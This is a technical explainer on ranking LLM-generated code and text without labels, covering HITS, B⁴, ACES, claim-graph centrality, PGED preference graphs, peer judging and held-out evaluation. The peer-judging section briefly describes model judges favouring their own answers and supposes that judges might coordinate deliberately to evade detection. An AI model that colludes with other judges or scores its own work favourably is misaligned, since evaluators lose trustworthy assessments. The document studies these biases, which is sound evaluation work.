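HITS scores the tests by the leading eigenvector of *M*<sup>⊤</sup>*M*, whose entries count the solutions that pass each pair of tests. Dividing by the number of solutions *n* and using the formula above, an entry for two different tests is

$$\frac{(M^\top M)_{jk}}{n} = p_j\,p_k + \pi(1-\pi)\,\delta_j\,\delta_k$$

The first term depends only on how easy the tests are, and it is often much larger than the second. If half the solutions are correct and both tests have a pass rate of 0.8 and a discriminative power of 0.3, the first term is 0.64 and the second is 0.0225.

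Centring means subtracting each test's pass rate from its column before multiplying. This turns the counts into covariances and removes the first term. A test that every solution passes becomes a column of zeros, so it gets no weight.

Centring can make the ranking worse, though. HITS puts A and B above E because they pass t1, which gets a high score for being easy. With the centred reliabilities as weights, and the sign chosen so that t2 is positive, t1 gets a negative weight, which puts E first with a score of 2. A and B score 1.67, and C and D score −1.33.

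### B⁴: comparing explanations of the whole table

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024) reuse the model from their analysis of pass counts for their selector, B⁴. In that model, an incorrect solution passes a correct test with probability θ<sub>1</sub> and an incorrect test with probability θ<sub>0</sub>. They add θ<sub>*x*</sub>, the probability that a solution is correct, and θ<sub>*y*</sub>, the probability that a test is correct.

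They then look for the most probable labelling of all solutions and tests, given the observed pass matrix. By Bayes' theorem, a labelling's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability (its probability before anyone sees the matrix) times the probability of the matrix under that labelling. With 100 solutions and 100 tests, there are 2<sup>200</sup> labellings.

Most labellings are impossible under the model, because all correct solutions must have identical rows and the correct tests must be exactly the ones those solutions pass. Chen, Hong and colleagues also give the same label to all solutions with identical rows, since the table doesn't distinguish them. This leaves one labelling for each consensus set, so the example has only three to compare.

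The four probabilities are unknown, so the method averages over their possible values. Chen, Hong and colleagues describe their prior beliefs about each one with a Beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. The averages then reduce to the Beta function

$$\mathrm{Beta}(u,v)=\int_0^1 \theta^{u-1}(1-\theta)^{v-1}\,d\theta$$

which standard software can compute. The score of a consensus set is the product of four such functions, which explains the method's name:

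$$\mathrm{Beta}(n_1+1,\,N_1-n_1+1)\cdot\mathrm{Beta}(n_0+1,\,N_0-n_0+b)\cdot\mathrm{Beta}(n_x+a,\,n-n_x+1)\cdot\mathrm{Beta}(n_y+a,\,m-n_y+1)$$

Here *n<sub>x</sub>* and *n<sub>y</sub>* are the numbers of solutions and tests in the set. *N*<sub>1</sub> is the number of pairs made up of a solution outside the set and a test inside it, and *n*<sub>1</sub> is the number of those pairs in which the solution passes the test. *N*<sub>0</sub> and *n*<sub>0</sub> are the same counts for pairs in which both the solution and the test are outside the set. The settings *a* and *b* control the priors.

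With *a* = *b* = 10, the example gives:

| Group assumed correct | Other solutions' passes on "correct" tests | Other solutions' passes on "wrong" tests | Score relative to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 of 9 | 2 of 3 | 1 |
| C and D | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0.02 |
| E | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 0.0005 |

The third column decides the result. If C and D were correct, t2 and t3 would be wrong, but A, B and E all pass both. Such coincidences are rare under the prior, so this explanation gets a low score. Unlike CodeT, B⁴ therefore also uses test results from outside the consensus set.

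### What the priors encode

Chen, Hong and colleagues based the priors for θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>0</sub> on values they measured for five models on HumanEval, using trusted solutions. The values of θ<sub>1</sub> were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so its prior is uniform. Most values of θ<sub>0</sub> were near zero, because an incorrect program passes a wrong test only if it happens to match that test's error. The prior for θ<sub>0</sub> therefore favours small values, and *b* controls how strongly. The priors for θ<sub>*x*</sub> and θ<sub>*y*</sub> favour large consensus sets, as CodeT does, and *a* controls how strongly.

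The error in B⁴'s estimated posterior is provably bounded by how far these priors are from the true distributions. With perfect priors, B⁴ would therefore be optimal under the model.

The main experiments set *a* to 1,000 and *b* to 10,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000, which are hard to read as real beliefs. An *a* of 1,000 implies that about 99.9% of solutions and tests are correct, and a *b* of 10,000 implies that θ<sub>0</sub> averages about 0.0001, compared with the 0.1 taken from CodeGen's outputs. In practice, *a* and *b* control how much the score rewards large groups and how much it penalises coincidences.

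The choice of *a* and *b* can change which solutions B⁴ picks. If we add two more solutions like C, B⁴ picks C's group with *a* = *b* = 10, but with *a* = 1,000 and *b* = 10,000 it picks A and B, whose score is about 44 times that of C's group. If we instead add two more tests like t4, B⁴ picks C and D with both settings.

The prior for θ<sub>0</sub> also handles shared misreadings worst, because they make incorrect solutions pass incorrect tests. Chen, Hong and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also suggest a larger *b* for models that misread problems more often, but their own derivation implies a smaller *b*, because a larger one assumes that incorrect solutions pass incorrect tests less often.

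### What B⁴ gained

Chen, Hong and colleagues compared B⁴ with other selectors on the same pass matrices. They left out problems where all or none of the solutions were correct. Averaged over models and benchmarks, the three settings improved on CodeT's pass@1 by 6.1% to 7.5% in relative terms. On hard problems, where fewer than half the solutions were correct, the gain was 10.1% to 12.0%. The table shows pass@1 on the hard problems for the Codex model code-davinci-002:

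| Benchmark | Random | Pass count | CodeT | B⁴, three settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 19.2% | 43.2% | 54.6% | 52.9–56.9% |
| MBPP | 23.9% | 46.4% | 53.9% | 55.1–58.0% |
| APPS introductory | 17.6% | 29.5% | 41.6% | 46.6–48.3% |
| APPS interview | 11.2% | 22.4% | 30.6% | 35.1–35.9% |
| APPS competition | 7.0% | 16.2% | 16.0% | 21.9–24.0% |

The largest reported gain, a 50% relative improvement over CodeT, comes from the last row, where pass@1 rose from 16.0% to 24.0%. This is a gain of 8 percentage points on the hardest subset, with the better settings.

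B⁴ didn't always do better than choosing the largest group of solutions. With DeepSeek-Coder on HumanEval, that method reached 80.4% over all the problems in the comparison, and the three B⁴ settings reached 78.5% to 80.5%. The paper also defines CodeT's score as a plain product, without the square root, so B⁴'s gain over the square-root version could be different if the experiments used the plain product.

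### ACES: checking each test against the others

B⁴ gives all correct tests the same θ<sub>1</sub>, so it doesn't distinguish a demanding test from an easy one. ACES, by Sun and colleagues, returns to a separate α<sub>*j*</sub> and β<sub>*j*</sub> for each test and estimates the test's discriminative power.

They first show why this is the right quantity for ranking. Suppose test *j* has weight *w<sub>j</sub>* and a solution's score is the total weight of the tests it passes. If the weights favour correct solutions on average, then under conditional independence

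$$\text{pass@}k \;\ge\; 1-\frac{n^-}{k}\,e^{-R/2}, \qquad R=\frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\delta_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

where *n*<sup>−</sup> is the number of incorrect solutions. With equal weights, *R* is *m* times the square of the mean discriminative power. If that mean is 0.25 and there are 100 incorrect solutions, the guarantee for pass@1 is empty until there are at least 148 tests. Among non-negative weights, *R* is largest when *w<sub>j</sub>* is proportional to δ<sub>*j*</sub> for informative tests and zero for the rest.

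To estimate δ<sub>*j*</sub> without labels, ACES holds out one test, ranks the solutions by the other tests, and checks whether the solutions that pass the held-out test rank higher than those that fail it. It measures this with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen passing solution ranks above a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as one half. An AUC of 1 means the test agrees fully with the others, 0 means it contradicts them, and 1/2 means no relation.

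Sun and colleagues link this leave-one-out AUC to discriminative power as follows. Draw one solution that passes test *j* and one that fails it, and let *A* be the probability that the other tests rank a correct solution above an incorrect one. There are three cases:

- The passing solution is correct and the failing one is not. It ranks higher with probability *A*.
- The passing solution is incorrect and the failing one is correct. It ranks higher with probability 1 − *A*.
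- Both are correct or both are incorrect. Each is equally likely to rank higher, so the probability is 1/2.

If the first two cases have probabilities *q*<sub>10</sub> and *q*<sub>01</sub>, the expected AUC is 1/2 + (*q*<sub>10</sub> − *q*<sub>01</sub>)(*A* − 1/2). Bayes' rule gives

$$q_{10}-q_{01}=\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{p_j(1-p_j)}\bigl[\alpha_j(1-\beta_j)-\beta_j(1-\alpha_j)\bigr]=\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{p_j(1-p_j)}\,\delta_j$$

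and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{AUC}_j]-\tfrac12=\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{p_j(1-p_j)}\left(A-\tfrac12\right)\delta_j$$

If the other tests rank correct solutions higher more often than not, *A* is above 1/2. A test's expected AUC is then above 1/2 exactly when the test is informative.

### ACES-C and ACES-O

ACES-C, the closed-form version, ranks by plain pass counts when it computes each leave-one-out AUC. It then multiplies by *p<sub>j</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>j</sub>*) to cancel the same factor in the identity:

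$$w_j=\max\left(0,\ \text{AUC}_j-\tfrac12\right)\cdot p_j(1-p_j)$$

With enough tests, *A* is nearly the same whichever test is held out, so the expected value before the cut-off at zero is roughly proportional to δ<sub>*j*</sub>.

ACES-C is close to one round of HITS with centred columns. In that round, a test's total covariance with the other tests equals *p<sub>j</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>j</sub>*) times the difference between the average scores of the solutions that pass it and those that fail it. ACES-C replaces that difference with the AUC minus 1/2 and drops tests that come out negative instead of giving them negative weight.

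ACES-C needs *A* to be above 1/2 for every held-out test. Sun and colleagues guarantee this by assuming that the mean discriminative power is large enough:

$$\bar\delta > 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{m}}$$

The mean in the example is 0.25, which would require at least 45 tests. With 500 tests, a mean of 0.075 is enough. The assumption allows many misleading tests as long as the informative ones outweigh them.

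Like the assumption that most annotators are better than random, this condition determines which of the two tasks that fit the example's table is chosen. If the task were to return the second-last item of the sorted list, C and D would be correct and the mean would be −0.17 instead of 0.25. Sun and colleagues used trusted labels to check tasks where some but not all solutions were correct, and found that the condition held on 83.1% of those in HumanEval and 71.1% of those in MBPP. A user without labels can't check whether it holds for a particular task.

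ACES-O, the optimised version, recalculates the AUCs as the weights change and maximises

$$J(w)=\sum_j w_j\left(\text{AUC}_j(w)-\tfrac12\right)$$

over non-negative weights that sum to 1. It first keeps only the 24 or 32 solutions with the highest pass counts. An AUC changes in jumps, so the method replaces it with a smooth approximation and improves the weights by gradient ascent, starting from equal weights.

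Sun and colleagues constructed an example that shows why repeating the estimate can help. It has three correct solutions, five incorrect ones, and ten tests, four of which are strongly misleading. One test separates the correct solutions from the incorrect ones perfectly, but the misleading tests distort the pass counts so much that its AUC is only 0.40, and ACES-C gives it no weight. ACES-C keeps two of the six informative tests and ranks an incorrect solution third. ACES-O gradually finds all six and ranks the correct solutions in the top three places.

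The same feedback can strengthen an error, because the objective rewards tests for agreeing with each other. If most tests share a mistake, ACES-O can move weight towards the tests that make it. ACES-C can do this in a single step. With two more tests like t4 in the example, C and D lead A and B by 4 passes to 3, and the weights from ACES-C increase that ratio to 4 to 1.

### A valid test that ACES-C drops

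With the original four tests, every leave-one-out AUC is below 1/2, so ACES-C gives all the tests zero weight and all five solutions tie. Adding good tests should help. Suppose the model writes two more tests like t2, which A, B and E pass and C and D fail. Only t4 is wrong among the six tests.

| Test | Passed by | AUC against the other tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | A, B, C, D | 0.25 | 0 |
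| t2, t3 and the two new tests | A, B, E | 1 | 0.12 each |
| t4 | C, D | 0 | 0 |

ACES-C correctly drops t4, but it also drops t1, the only test that shows E to be wrong. A, B and E then tie at 0.48, so a random choice among them is wrong one time in three. The pass count does better here because A and B pass 5 tests, E passes 4, and C and D pass 2. CodeT and B⁴ also choose A and B.

The AUC of t1 compares E, the only solution that fails it, with the four that pass. On the other five tests, A and B tie with E, while C and D score lower than E. This gives an AUC of (½ + ½ + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.25. Putting the example's true pass rates into the identity gives 0.67.

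Much of the gap comes from pairs of incorrect solutions. The identity assumes that C is as likely to rank above E as below it, whatever their results on t1. But C and D pass t1 and always rank below E, because their shared mistake makes them fail all four t2-type tests. This violates conditional independence and makes t1 look misleading.

The small number of tests makes the problem worse. The mean discriminative power is now 0.39, well below the 0.68 that the assumption requires for six tests. With ten tests of each kind, or 60 in total, the mean would still be 0.39 but would easily meet the lower requirement. The other tests like t1 would then rank A and B above E, raising each such test's AUC from 0.25 to 0.5. But an AUC of 0.5 still gives zero weight, so E would still tie with A and B. Adding more tests of the same kinds therefore can't fix the violated assumption.

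ACES-O would keep A and B slightly ahead. Its weights are never exactly zero, so t1 would keep a small positive weight. This only breaks the tie, because the method would still rate t1 as a bad test.

### How often the weights have the right sign

Sun and colleagues compared the weights with the tests' true discriminative powers on HumanEval, HumanEval+ and MBPP, leaving out tests that all solutions passed or all solutions failed. The signs of the weights identified at least 94.8% of the informative tests, so the method rarely loses a test like t1 on these benchmarks.

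The method is much worse at identifying misleading tests. On HumanEval, 18.8% of the tests were misleading, and about half of these kept a positive weight. On MBPP, 26.3% were misleading, and about two-thirds of these kept a positive weight. Assuming that every test is informative would be correct for 81.2% of the tests on HumanEval and 73.7% on MBPP. The signs from ACES-C were correct for at least 86% and 79%, a modest improvement.

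Most of the errors involved tests with a discriminative power near zero, which have little effect on the ranking. The sizes of the weights mattered more than their signs. When Sun and colleagues kept the tests with positive weights but counted them equally, pass@1 was at most 0.7 percentage points higher than with plain pass counts. Using the actual weights added another 1.8 to 1.9 points on each benchmark.

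## Answers that cannot be executed: claims, judges and preference graphs

The selectors described so far depend on running programs, but biographies, summaries and reviews of scientific papers cannot be executed. To build a graph of such outputs, researchers have a language model read them and determine the edges, for example by deciding whether an answer supports a claim or which of two answers is better.

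In a pass matrix, the solutions and tests may be wrong, but the edges are right. Solution A fails t4 no matter who runs it. When the edges come from a model instead of from execution, they can be wrong too. A model judge may change its verdict when two answers swap places or when it sees who wrote them. It may also make the same mistake every time, in which case collecting more verdicts doesn't help.

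The loss is smaller when a model can answer the question just by reading the text. It can check this way whether a paragraph states that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, but it has to know the facts to decide which of two paragraphs about her is more accurate. If models reliably knew the facts, there would be little need for the ranking.

### Joining responses to the claims they support

Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, rank the individual claims in long answers. Their method works as follows:

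1. Sample 5 or 10 responses to the same prompt.
2. Have the model split five of the responses into claims, the smallest distinct pieces of information, and merge claims that mean the same thing.
3. For each response and each claim, ask the model whether the response supports the claim. If it does, join them with an edge.
4. Score each claim by its centrality. To produce a more reliable answer, drop the low-scoring claims and have the model write up the rest.

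The simplest centrality counts the responses that support a claim. The alternative that worked best was closeness centrality, which measures how near a vertex is to all the others. In a connected graph with *N* vertices, the closeness of vertex *v* is

$$C(v) = \frac{N-1}{\sum_{u} \text{dist}(v,u)}$$

where the distance between two vertices is the number of edges on the shortest path between them.

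Suppose a model writes three short responses about Marie Curie. The first says that she was born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes and discovered polonium. The second says that she was born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes and was born in 1867. The third says that she was born in Warsaw and studied in Vienna, which is false. The graph has eight vertices:

| Claim | Supporting responses | Sum of distances | Closeness |
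|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Warsaw | 3 | 11 | 0.64 |
| Won two Nobel Prizes | 2 | 15 | 0.47 |
| Discovered polonium | 1 | 19 | 0.37 |
| Born in 1867 | 1 | 19 | 0.37 |
| Studied in Vienna | 1 | 21 | 0.33 |

Counting leaves the last three claims tied, but closeness ranks the false one, about Vienna, last. The claims about polonium and 1867 appear alongside two widely supported claims, while the Vienna claim appears alongside only one. This is weak evidence, and it would count equally against a true but unusual detail in a short response. A false claim that the model repeats in every response would get the top score under either measure.

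### How much closeness adds to counting

Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B on two sets of prompts about people and other subjects with Wikipedia pages. GPT-4-Turbo labelled each claim true or false by comparing it with the relevant page. The table shows the published results averaged over the twelve combinations of model, dataset and number of responses. AUROC is the probability that a true claim ranks above a false one. AUPRC summarises how well the scores pick out the false claims.

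| Score | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Number of supporting responses | 0.793 | 0.672 |
| The same plus the model's stated confidence | 0.807 | 0.697 |
| Closeness | 0.830 | 0.765 |
| PageRank | 0.764 | 0.658 |
| Eigenvector | 0.747 | 0.660 |
| Betweenness | 0.734 | 0.653 |

Closeness beat counting in all twelve combinations, by an average of 3.6 points on AUROC and 9.3 points on AUPRC. Jiang and colleagues report an average AUPRC gain of 6.8%, which matches closeness's lead in points over the stronger baseline in the second row.

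The other centralities mostly did worse than counting. On a two-sided graph, eigenvector centrality gives the same ranking as HITS, and its AUROC was always lower than that of counting. Betweenness measures how often a vertex lies on the shortest paths between other vertices. It is zero for any claim with a single supporting response, so it can't rank those claims against each other, which is where a ranking is most needed.

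Closeness probably beats counting partly because it breaks ties, since a count over five responses can take only a few values. Consistent with this, its average AUPRC lead was 10.7 points with five responses and 7.8 with ten.

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) later found almost no gain from graph methods. It tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, on biographies and on questions about science and geography. Its simple score averages the probability, estimated by a separate language model, that each response supports the claim, rather than counting yes-or-no verdicts. This average had the best AUPRC in all ten combinations of model and dataset. Its AUROC was always within 0.01 of the best method's, even though the graph methods could use the best of several centralities.

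On biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, closeness had an AUROC of 0.800 and the simple average 0.794. Closeness may have added so little because the averaged probabilities rarely tie, but the two studies also used different models and data, so this isn't certain.

Building the graph also takes more model calls, because the model has to split every sampled response into claims and merge the results. For ten sampled responses, a graph method needs 31 model calls and the simple average needs 11, according to Bouchard and colleagues' formulas. They recommend the simple average as the default, with as few as five samples. It is also safer for users who want to read the scores as probabilities, since PageRank and betweenness were very poorly calibrated.

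### Other ways to use a claim graph

Later methods score the graph differently or add outside evidence to it. *SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) arranges the responses and claims into a tree of nested clusters, choosing the tree that most compactly describes a random walk on the graph. A claim at the edge of the graph gets a higher uncertainty score than one in a dense part. The paper reports better results than its baselines across 24 model-dataset pairs, but only four involve long answers.

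*SimulRAG* (2025) applies closeness centrality to scientific answers, using a model judge to decide each edge. It also uses a model to identify which claims a scientific simulator could check. Part of the answer can then be checked by execution, although a model still chooses the claims.

*GRACE* (2026) adds prior knowledge to the graph and gives claims linked to that knowledge a higher closeness. It then labels each claim as grounded, refuted or on the boundary between the two. A true claim about something new can be labelled as on the boundary because nothing in the prior knowledge supports it. The method isn't label-free, since its ranking depends on the prior knowledge being right.

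### Preference graphs and cycles

For qualities such as clarity or usefulness, there may be no separate claims to check. A model judge can instead compare two outputs and pick the better one. In a preference graph, each output is a vertex and each verdict is a directed edge from the preferred output to the other, whereas the edges of an agreement graph are undirected.

A judge's verdicts may not fit any ranking. If a judge prefers W to X, X to Y and Y to W, the preference graph contains a cycle, and every ranking of the three outputs contradicts at least one verdict. In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o compared ten Llama3-70B responses for each task. Its verdicts contained a cycle for 64% of the HumanEval tasks and 38% of the MATH tasks.

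These figures are less serious than they sound, because a single cycle is enough for a task to count toward the 64%, even if its graph is otherwise almost entirely consistent. Ten responses form 120 groups of three, and a judge that picked at random for every pair would produce a cycle in about 30 of them. Cycles are also expected when several responses are equally good, because there is no right verdict between them.

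The lack of cycles isn't evidence of accuracy either. A judge that always prefers the longer answer produces a perfectly consistent ranking by length.

### How PGED removes cycles

Hu and colleagues' method, PGED, combines the verdicts of several judges and then deletes the ones that stand in the way of a ranking:

1. Add up the judges' graphs. The weight of the arrow from one output to another is the number of times the judges preferred the first.
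2. Look for the order of outputs that contradicts the smallest total weight of arrows.
3. Delete the arrows that contradict this order, which leaves a graph without cycles.
4. Rank each output by the number of others that can be reached from it by following the remaining arrows.

Finding the best order is computationally hard in general, so PGED uses a shortcut. It repeatedly places outputs with no remaining losses at the front and outputs with no remaining wins at the back. When neither kind remains, it places the output with the largest surplus of wins over losses next from the front.

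For example, suppose three judges all prefer W to X and X to Y, but two of them prefer Y to W. The surpluses are 2 for W, 0 for X and −2 for Y, so PGED ranks them W, X, Y. This order contradicts two verdicts, while the other two orders around the cycle each contradict four. PGED deletes the two verdicts for Y over W, even though most of the judges preferred Y to W.

Merging can also create cycles that appear in no individual judge's preferences. Suppose one judge ranks three outputs W, X, Y from best to worst, another ranks them X, Y, W, and a third ranks them Y, W, X. Each judge is consistent, but the majority prefers W to X, X to Y and Y to W. The three rankings contradict equally many verdicts, so choosing among them is arbitrary.

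Hu and colleagues prove that PGED recovers the true preferences with high probability if there are enough judges, each judge errs independently, and each is right more than half the time on every pair. The guarantee is of little use for a small panel. If *N* judges each reverse a true preference with probability 0.5 − ε, and ten responses have a complete true order, the lower bound on the probability is

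$$1 - 90\,e^{-N\varepsilon^2/2}$$

For judges that are right 70% of the time, this stays at or below zero until there are about 225 of them, whereas the experiments used three or four.

### What PGED gained

In the main experiment, Qwen2-72B generated ten responses to each task, and three much smaller models (Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B) judged them. The last column averages results on five benchmarks, which cover code, mathematics, general instructions and assistant tasks.

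| Method | HumanEval | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B answering once | 57.93 | 72.75 | 51.29 |
| Qwen2-72B as the only judge | 60.97 | 74.73 | 53.07 |
| The same, with cycles removed | 68.90 | 75.33 | 55.02 |
| Majority vote of the three small judges | 66.18 | 74.77 | 53.73 |
| PGED without removing cycles | 69.25 | 74.29 | 54.87 |
| PGED | 71.86 | 76.57 | 56.98 |

Merging the three judges' graphs raised the average by 3.6 points over a single answer, and removing cycles added another 2.1. The three small judges did better than one large judge, even after Hu and colleagues removed the cycles from the large judge's verdicts.

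Hu and colleagues didn't compare PGED with CodeT or any other method that runs generated tests, which would be the natural comparison for code. The HumanEval result therefore doesn't show that judges are a good substitute for tests.

PGED also ranked 30 models from AlpacaEval, an instruction-following benchmark, using four larger judges. The rank correlation with AlpacaEval's own ranking averaged 0.725 across several ways of combining the results, compared with 0.707 without removing cycles. AlpacaEval is itself an automatic evaluator, so a judge's agreement with it could simply reflect shared preferences.

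### PageRank, HITS and other centralities on the same verdicts

Removing arrows is one way to get a ranking from pairwise verdicts. In *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared eight ways on the same judgements. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to pick the better of two scientific papers from their titles and abstracts. The model then compared 5% of the possible pairs among 634 submissions to the ICLR 2025 conference, or about 10,000 pairs, so each paper appeared in about 32 comparisons. The reference ranking came from human reviewers' average scores.

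Four of the methods were centralities. Eigenvector centrality scores each paper by the scores of the papers it beat, as Landau proposed for chess players. Katz centrality also gives every paper a small constant score, so that a win over a paper with no wins still counts. PageRank divides each paper's score among the papers that beat it.

The table shows four of the eight measures. Decision accuracy is the share of accept-or-reject decisions predicted correctly, and MAP@20 measures the quality of the top 20 places.

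| Aggregation | Decision accuracy | AUC | Rank correlation | MAP@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvector | 0.707 | 0.738 | 0.407 | 0.458 |
| Katz | 0.707 | 0.738 | 0.410 | 0.456 |
| HITS | 0.678 | 0.702 | 0.364 | 0.392 |
| PageRank | 0.716 | 0.739 | 0.409 | 0.541 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.719 | 0.741 | 0.409 | 0.708 |

PageRank was the best of the four centralities on six of the eight measures, and Katz was slightly better on the other two. HITS was the worst on all eight.

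HITS probably did poorly because its two kinds of score suit solutions and tests better than they suit winners and losers. On a preference graph, one score is high for papers that win, and the other is high for papers that lose to strong papers. A win then counts most when the beaten paper has lost to many strong ones, so HITS gives extra credit for beating weak papers, while eigenvector centrality and PageRank give it for beating strong ones.

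The Bradley–Terry model, which isn't a centrality, did best overall. It gives each paper *i* a quality θ<sub>*i*</sub> and assumes that the judge prefers *i* to *j* with probability

$$\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}$$

It then chooses the qualities that make the observed verdicts most probable. Its lead over PageRank was almost entirely in the top 20 places, where a few papers can change the result, so this is modest evidence that it is better in general.

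The judge mattered much more than the aggregation method. Before Zheng and colleagues trained the judge model on human review scores, its verdicts gave a rank correlation of only 0.084 with the reviewers, even when aggregated with Bradley–Terry. The untrained model tended to favour a paper because of its position in the prompt, and this bias carried over into the final ranking. Training largely removed the bias, but it used human scores, so the judge is no longer label-free.

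### Models that judge one another

The models under test can also serve as the judges when the aim is to rank models instead of single answers. In *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024) start from groups of three, where each model judges the other two. If the two better models judge correctly, both identify the third as worse. The third model judges only the other two, so its vote can't change that result. Repeating this with different groups of three produces a full ranking.

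The method relies on better models also being better judges, at least to the extent that they can recognise a weaker model. Hu and colleagues' results cast some doubt on this. Mistral-7B solved 23.17% of the HumanEval tasks itself, while Qwen2-72B solved 57.93%. But when each served as the only judge of the same ten responses, Mistral-7B's choices were correct for 67.24% of the tasks and Qwen2-72B's for 60.97%. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the two were about equally good judges.

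*PeerRank* (2026) has every model take part as both author and judge. In its main study, 12 models generated 420 questions, answered them and scored one another's answers. If every model scores every answer, that makes 60,480 scores, none of which needs a reference answer. The study measured three biases in them:

- Self bias is the difference between the score a model gives its own answers and the score its peers give them.
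- Name bias is the change in an answer's score when the judge can see which model wrote it.
- Position bias is the change in an answer's score when it appears earlier or later in the list.

An evaluator can reduce these biases by leaving out self-scores, hiding the models' names and shuffling the answers. But a judge may still prefer answers that resemble its own, and models from the same family may still favour one another. Judges that coordinate deliberately would be even harder to detect.

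### When judges of unknown quality reveal the true ranking

A judge's unknown error rates don't always prevent a correct ranking. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the judge can give only two grades, the true ranking is identifiable under mild assumptions, even if the judge is weak. With three or more grades, no amount of data is enough to identify the ranking unless something else is known about the judge.

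The two-grade case is easy to derive. Suppose a judge approves good answers with probability *a* and bad ones with probability *b*, and a share *q* of a model's answers are good. The judge then approves this share of the model's answers:

$$aq + b(1-q) = b + (a-b)q$$

Suppose a judge approves good answers with probability *a* and bad answers with probability *b*. If *a* is larger than *b*, a model's approval rate rises with *q*, its share of good answers, so the model with the higher approval rate has the larger share of good answers. For a poor judge with *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.4, models with 90% and 50% good answers get approval rates of 67% and 55%. Someone who doesn't know *a* and *b* can't work out the 90% and 50% from these rates, but can still rank the models correctly.

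With three grades, the same data can fit opposite rankings. Suppose a judge grades 100 answers from each of two models as poor (0 points), fair (1 point) or excellent (2 points):

| | Poor | Fair | Excellent | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P, as graded | 40 | 20 | 40 | 1.00 |
| Model Q, as graded | 5 | 85 | 10 | 1.05 |
| Model P, if the judge is too strict | 40 | 0 | 60 | 1.20 |
| Model Q, if the judge is too strict | 5 | 80 | 15 | 1.10 |

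Q is better if the judge makes no mistakes, but P is better if the judge marks a third of the excellent answers down to fair and grades the rest correctly. Both cases produce the same grades, and the judge treats the two models alike in both, so grading more answers can't settle which is right. A few answers with trusted grades could, because they would show how strict the judge is.

This is a reason to ask judges for only two grades, such as acceptable or not, when the judges' quality is unknown. However, the ranking then does not reflect the difference between an acceptable answer and an excellent one.

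Even the two-grade result requires *a* and *b* to be the same for every model, which self-bias violates. Suppose the judge above approves 90% of its own good answers and 60% of its own bad ones. If half of its answers are good, it approves 75% of them. It approves only 61% of a rival's answers, even though 70% of those are good.

### RankLLM and rankings that need an answer key

*RankLLM* (2026) looks similar to these methods because it also ranks models by passing scores through a graph, with models on one side and benchmark questions on the other. A model gets a larger score increase for answering a difficult question correctly, and a question's difficulty rises when strong models get it wrong. As in HITS, each side's scores depend on the other's.

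But RankLLM needs the correct answer to every question before it can draw an edge. It determines how much each question should count once the answers have been marked, whereas PeerRank and the triplet method try to do without an answer key. Because its key is trusted, RankLLM can treat a question as hard when most models fail it. Without a trusted key, the question might be hard, or the expected answer might be wrong, as in t4.

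## Checking the ranking against held-out evaluation

Measuring how often a ranking is right requires some trusted answers, even though producing the ranking does not. A sample of labelled tasks is enough, so a user with thousands of tasks may need trusted tests for only a few hundred.

### Testing a frozen method

The procedure is:

1. Draw a random sample of the tasks that the ranking will have to handle, and write trusted tests or labels for them.
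2. Use some of these tasks to choose the settings, such as the number of generated tests or the values of *a* and *b* in B⁴.
3. Freeze the method, including its prompts, models, settings and rule for breaking ties.
4. Run it on the remaining tasks and store its choices before looking at the labels.
5. Score the choices task by task, and score the baselines on the same solutions and generated tests.

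Without step 3, the labels can leak into the method through its settings. Sun and colleagues ran ACES-O with a learning rate of 0.01 on HumanEval and 0.05 on HumanEval+. The problems, solutions and generated tests were the same for both benchmarks, so a method with frozen settings would have made the same choices on both. The effect is probably small, because pass@1 varied by at most 2 percentage points across a wide range of learning rates, but ACES-O's lead over ACES-C on HumanEval is also small, at 1.2 points.

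Trusted tests can also miss errors. A random GPT-3.5-Turbo solution passed HumanEval's own tests 68.38% of the time and the stricter HumanEval+ tests 58.75% of the time. About one in seven of the solutions that passed the original tests was therefore wrong.

### Three measures for three questions

- **pass@1** is the share of tasks where the top-ranked solution is correct. It matters most to someone who will use one program.
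- **AUC within a task** is the probability that a random correct solution ranks above a random incorrect one. It matters when the ranking decides which half of the pool to discard or which programs to repair.
- **Rank correlation across models** compares two orderings of models, one from the label-free score and one from trusted tests. It matters when the aim is to find the better model.

A method can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose a pool has 100 correct and 100 incorrect solutions, and the method ranks one incorrect solution first, followed by all the correct ones. The AUC is 0.99, but pass@1 is 0.

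The small example that Sun and colleagues constructed, with three correct and five incorrect solutions, shows a milder version of this:

| Method | pass@1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Pass count | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| ACES-C | 1 | 0.77 |
| ACES-O | 1 | 1.00 |

ACES-C ranks two correct solutions first but gives the third a score of zero, the same score as three incorrect ones. Either version of ACES would therefore work equally well for choosing one program, but keeping every correct program would require ACES-O.

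The AUC has to be computed separately for each task and then averaged. Suppose every solution to an easy task is correct and passes nine tests, and every solution to a hard task is wrong and passes two. Pooling the two tasks gives a perfect AUC, although the pass count can't rank the solutions to either task.

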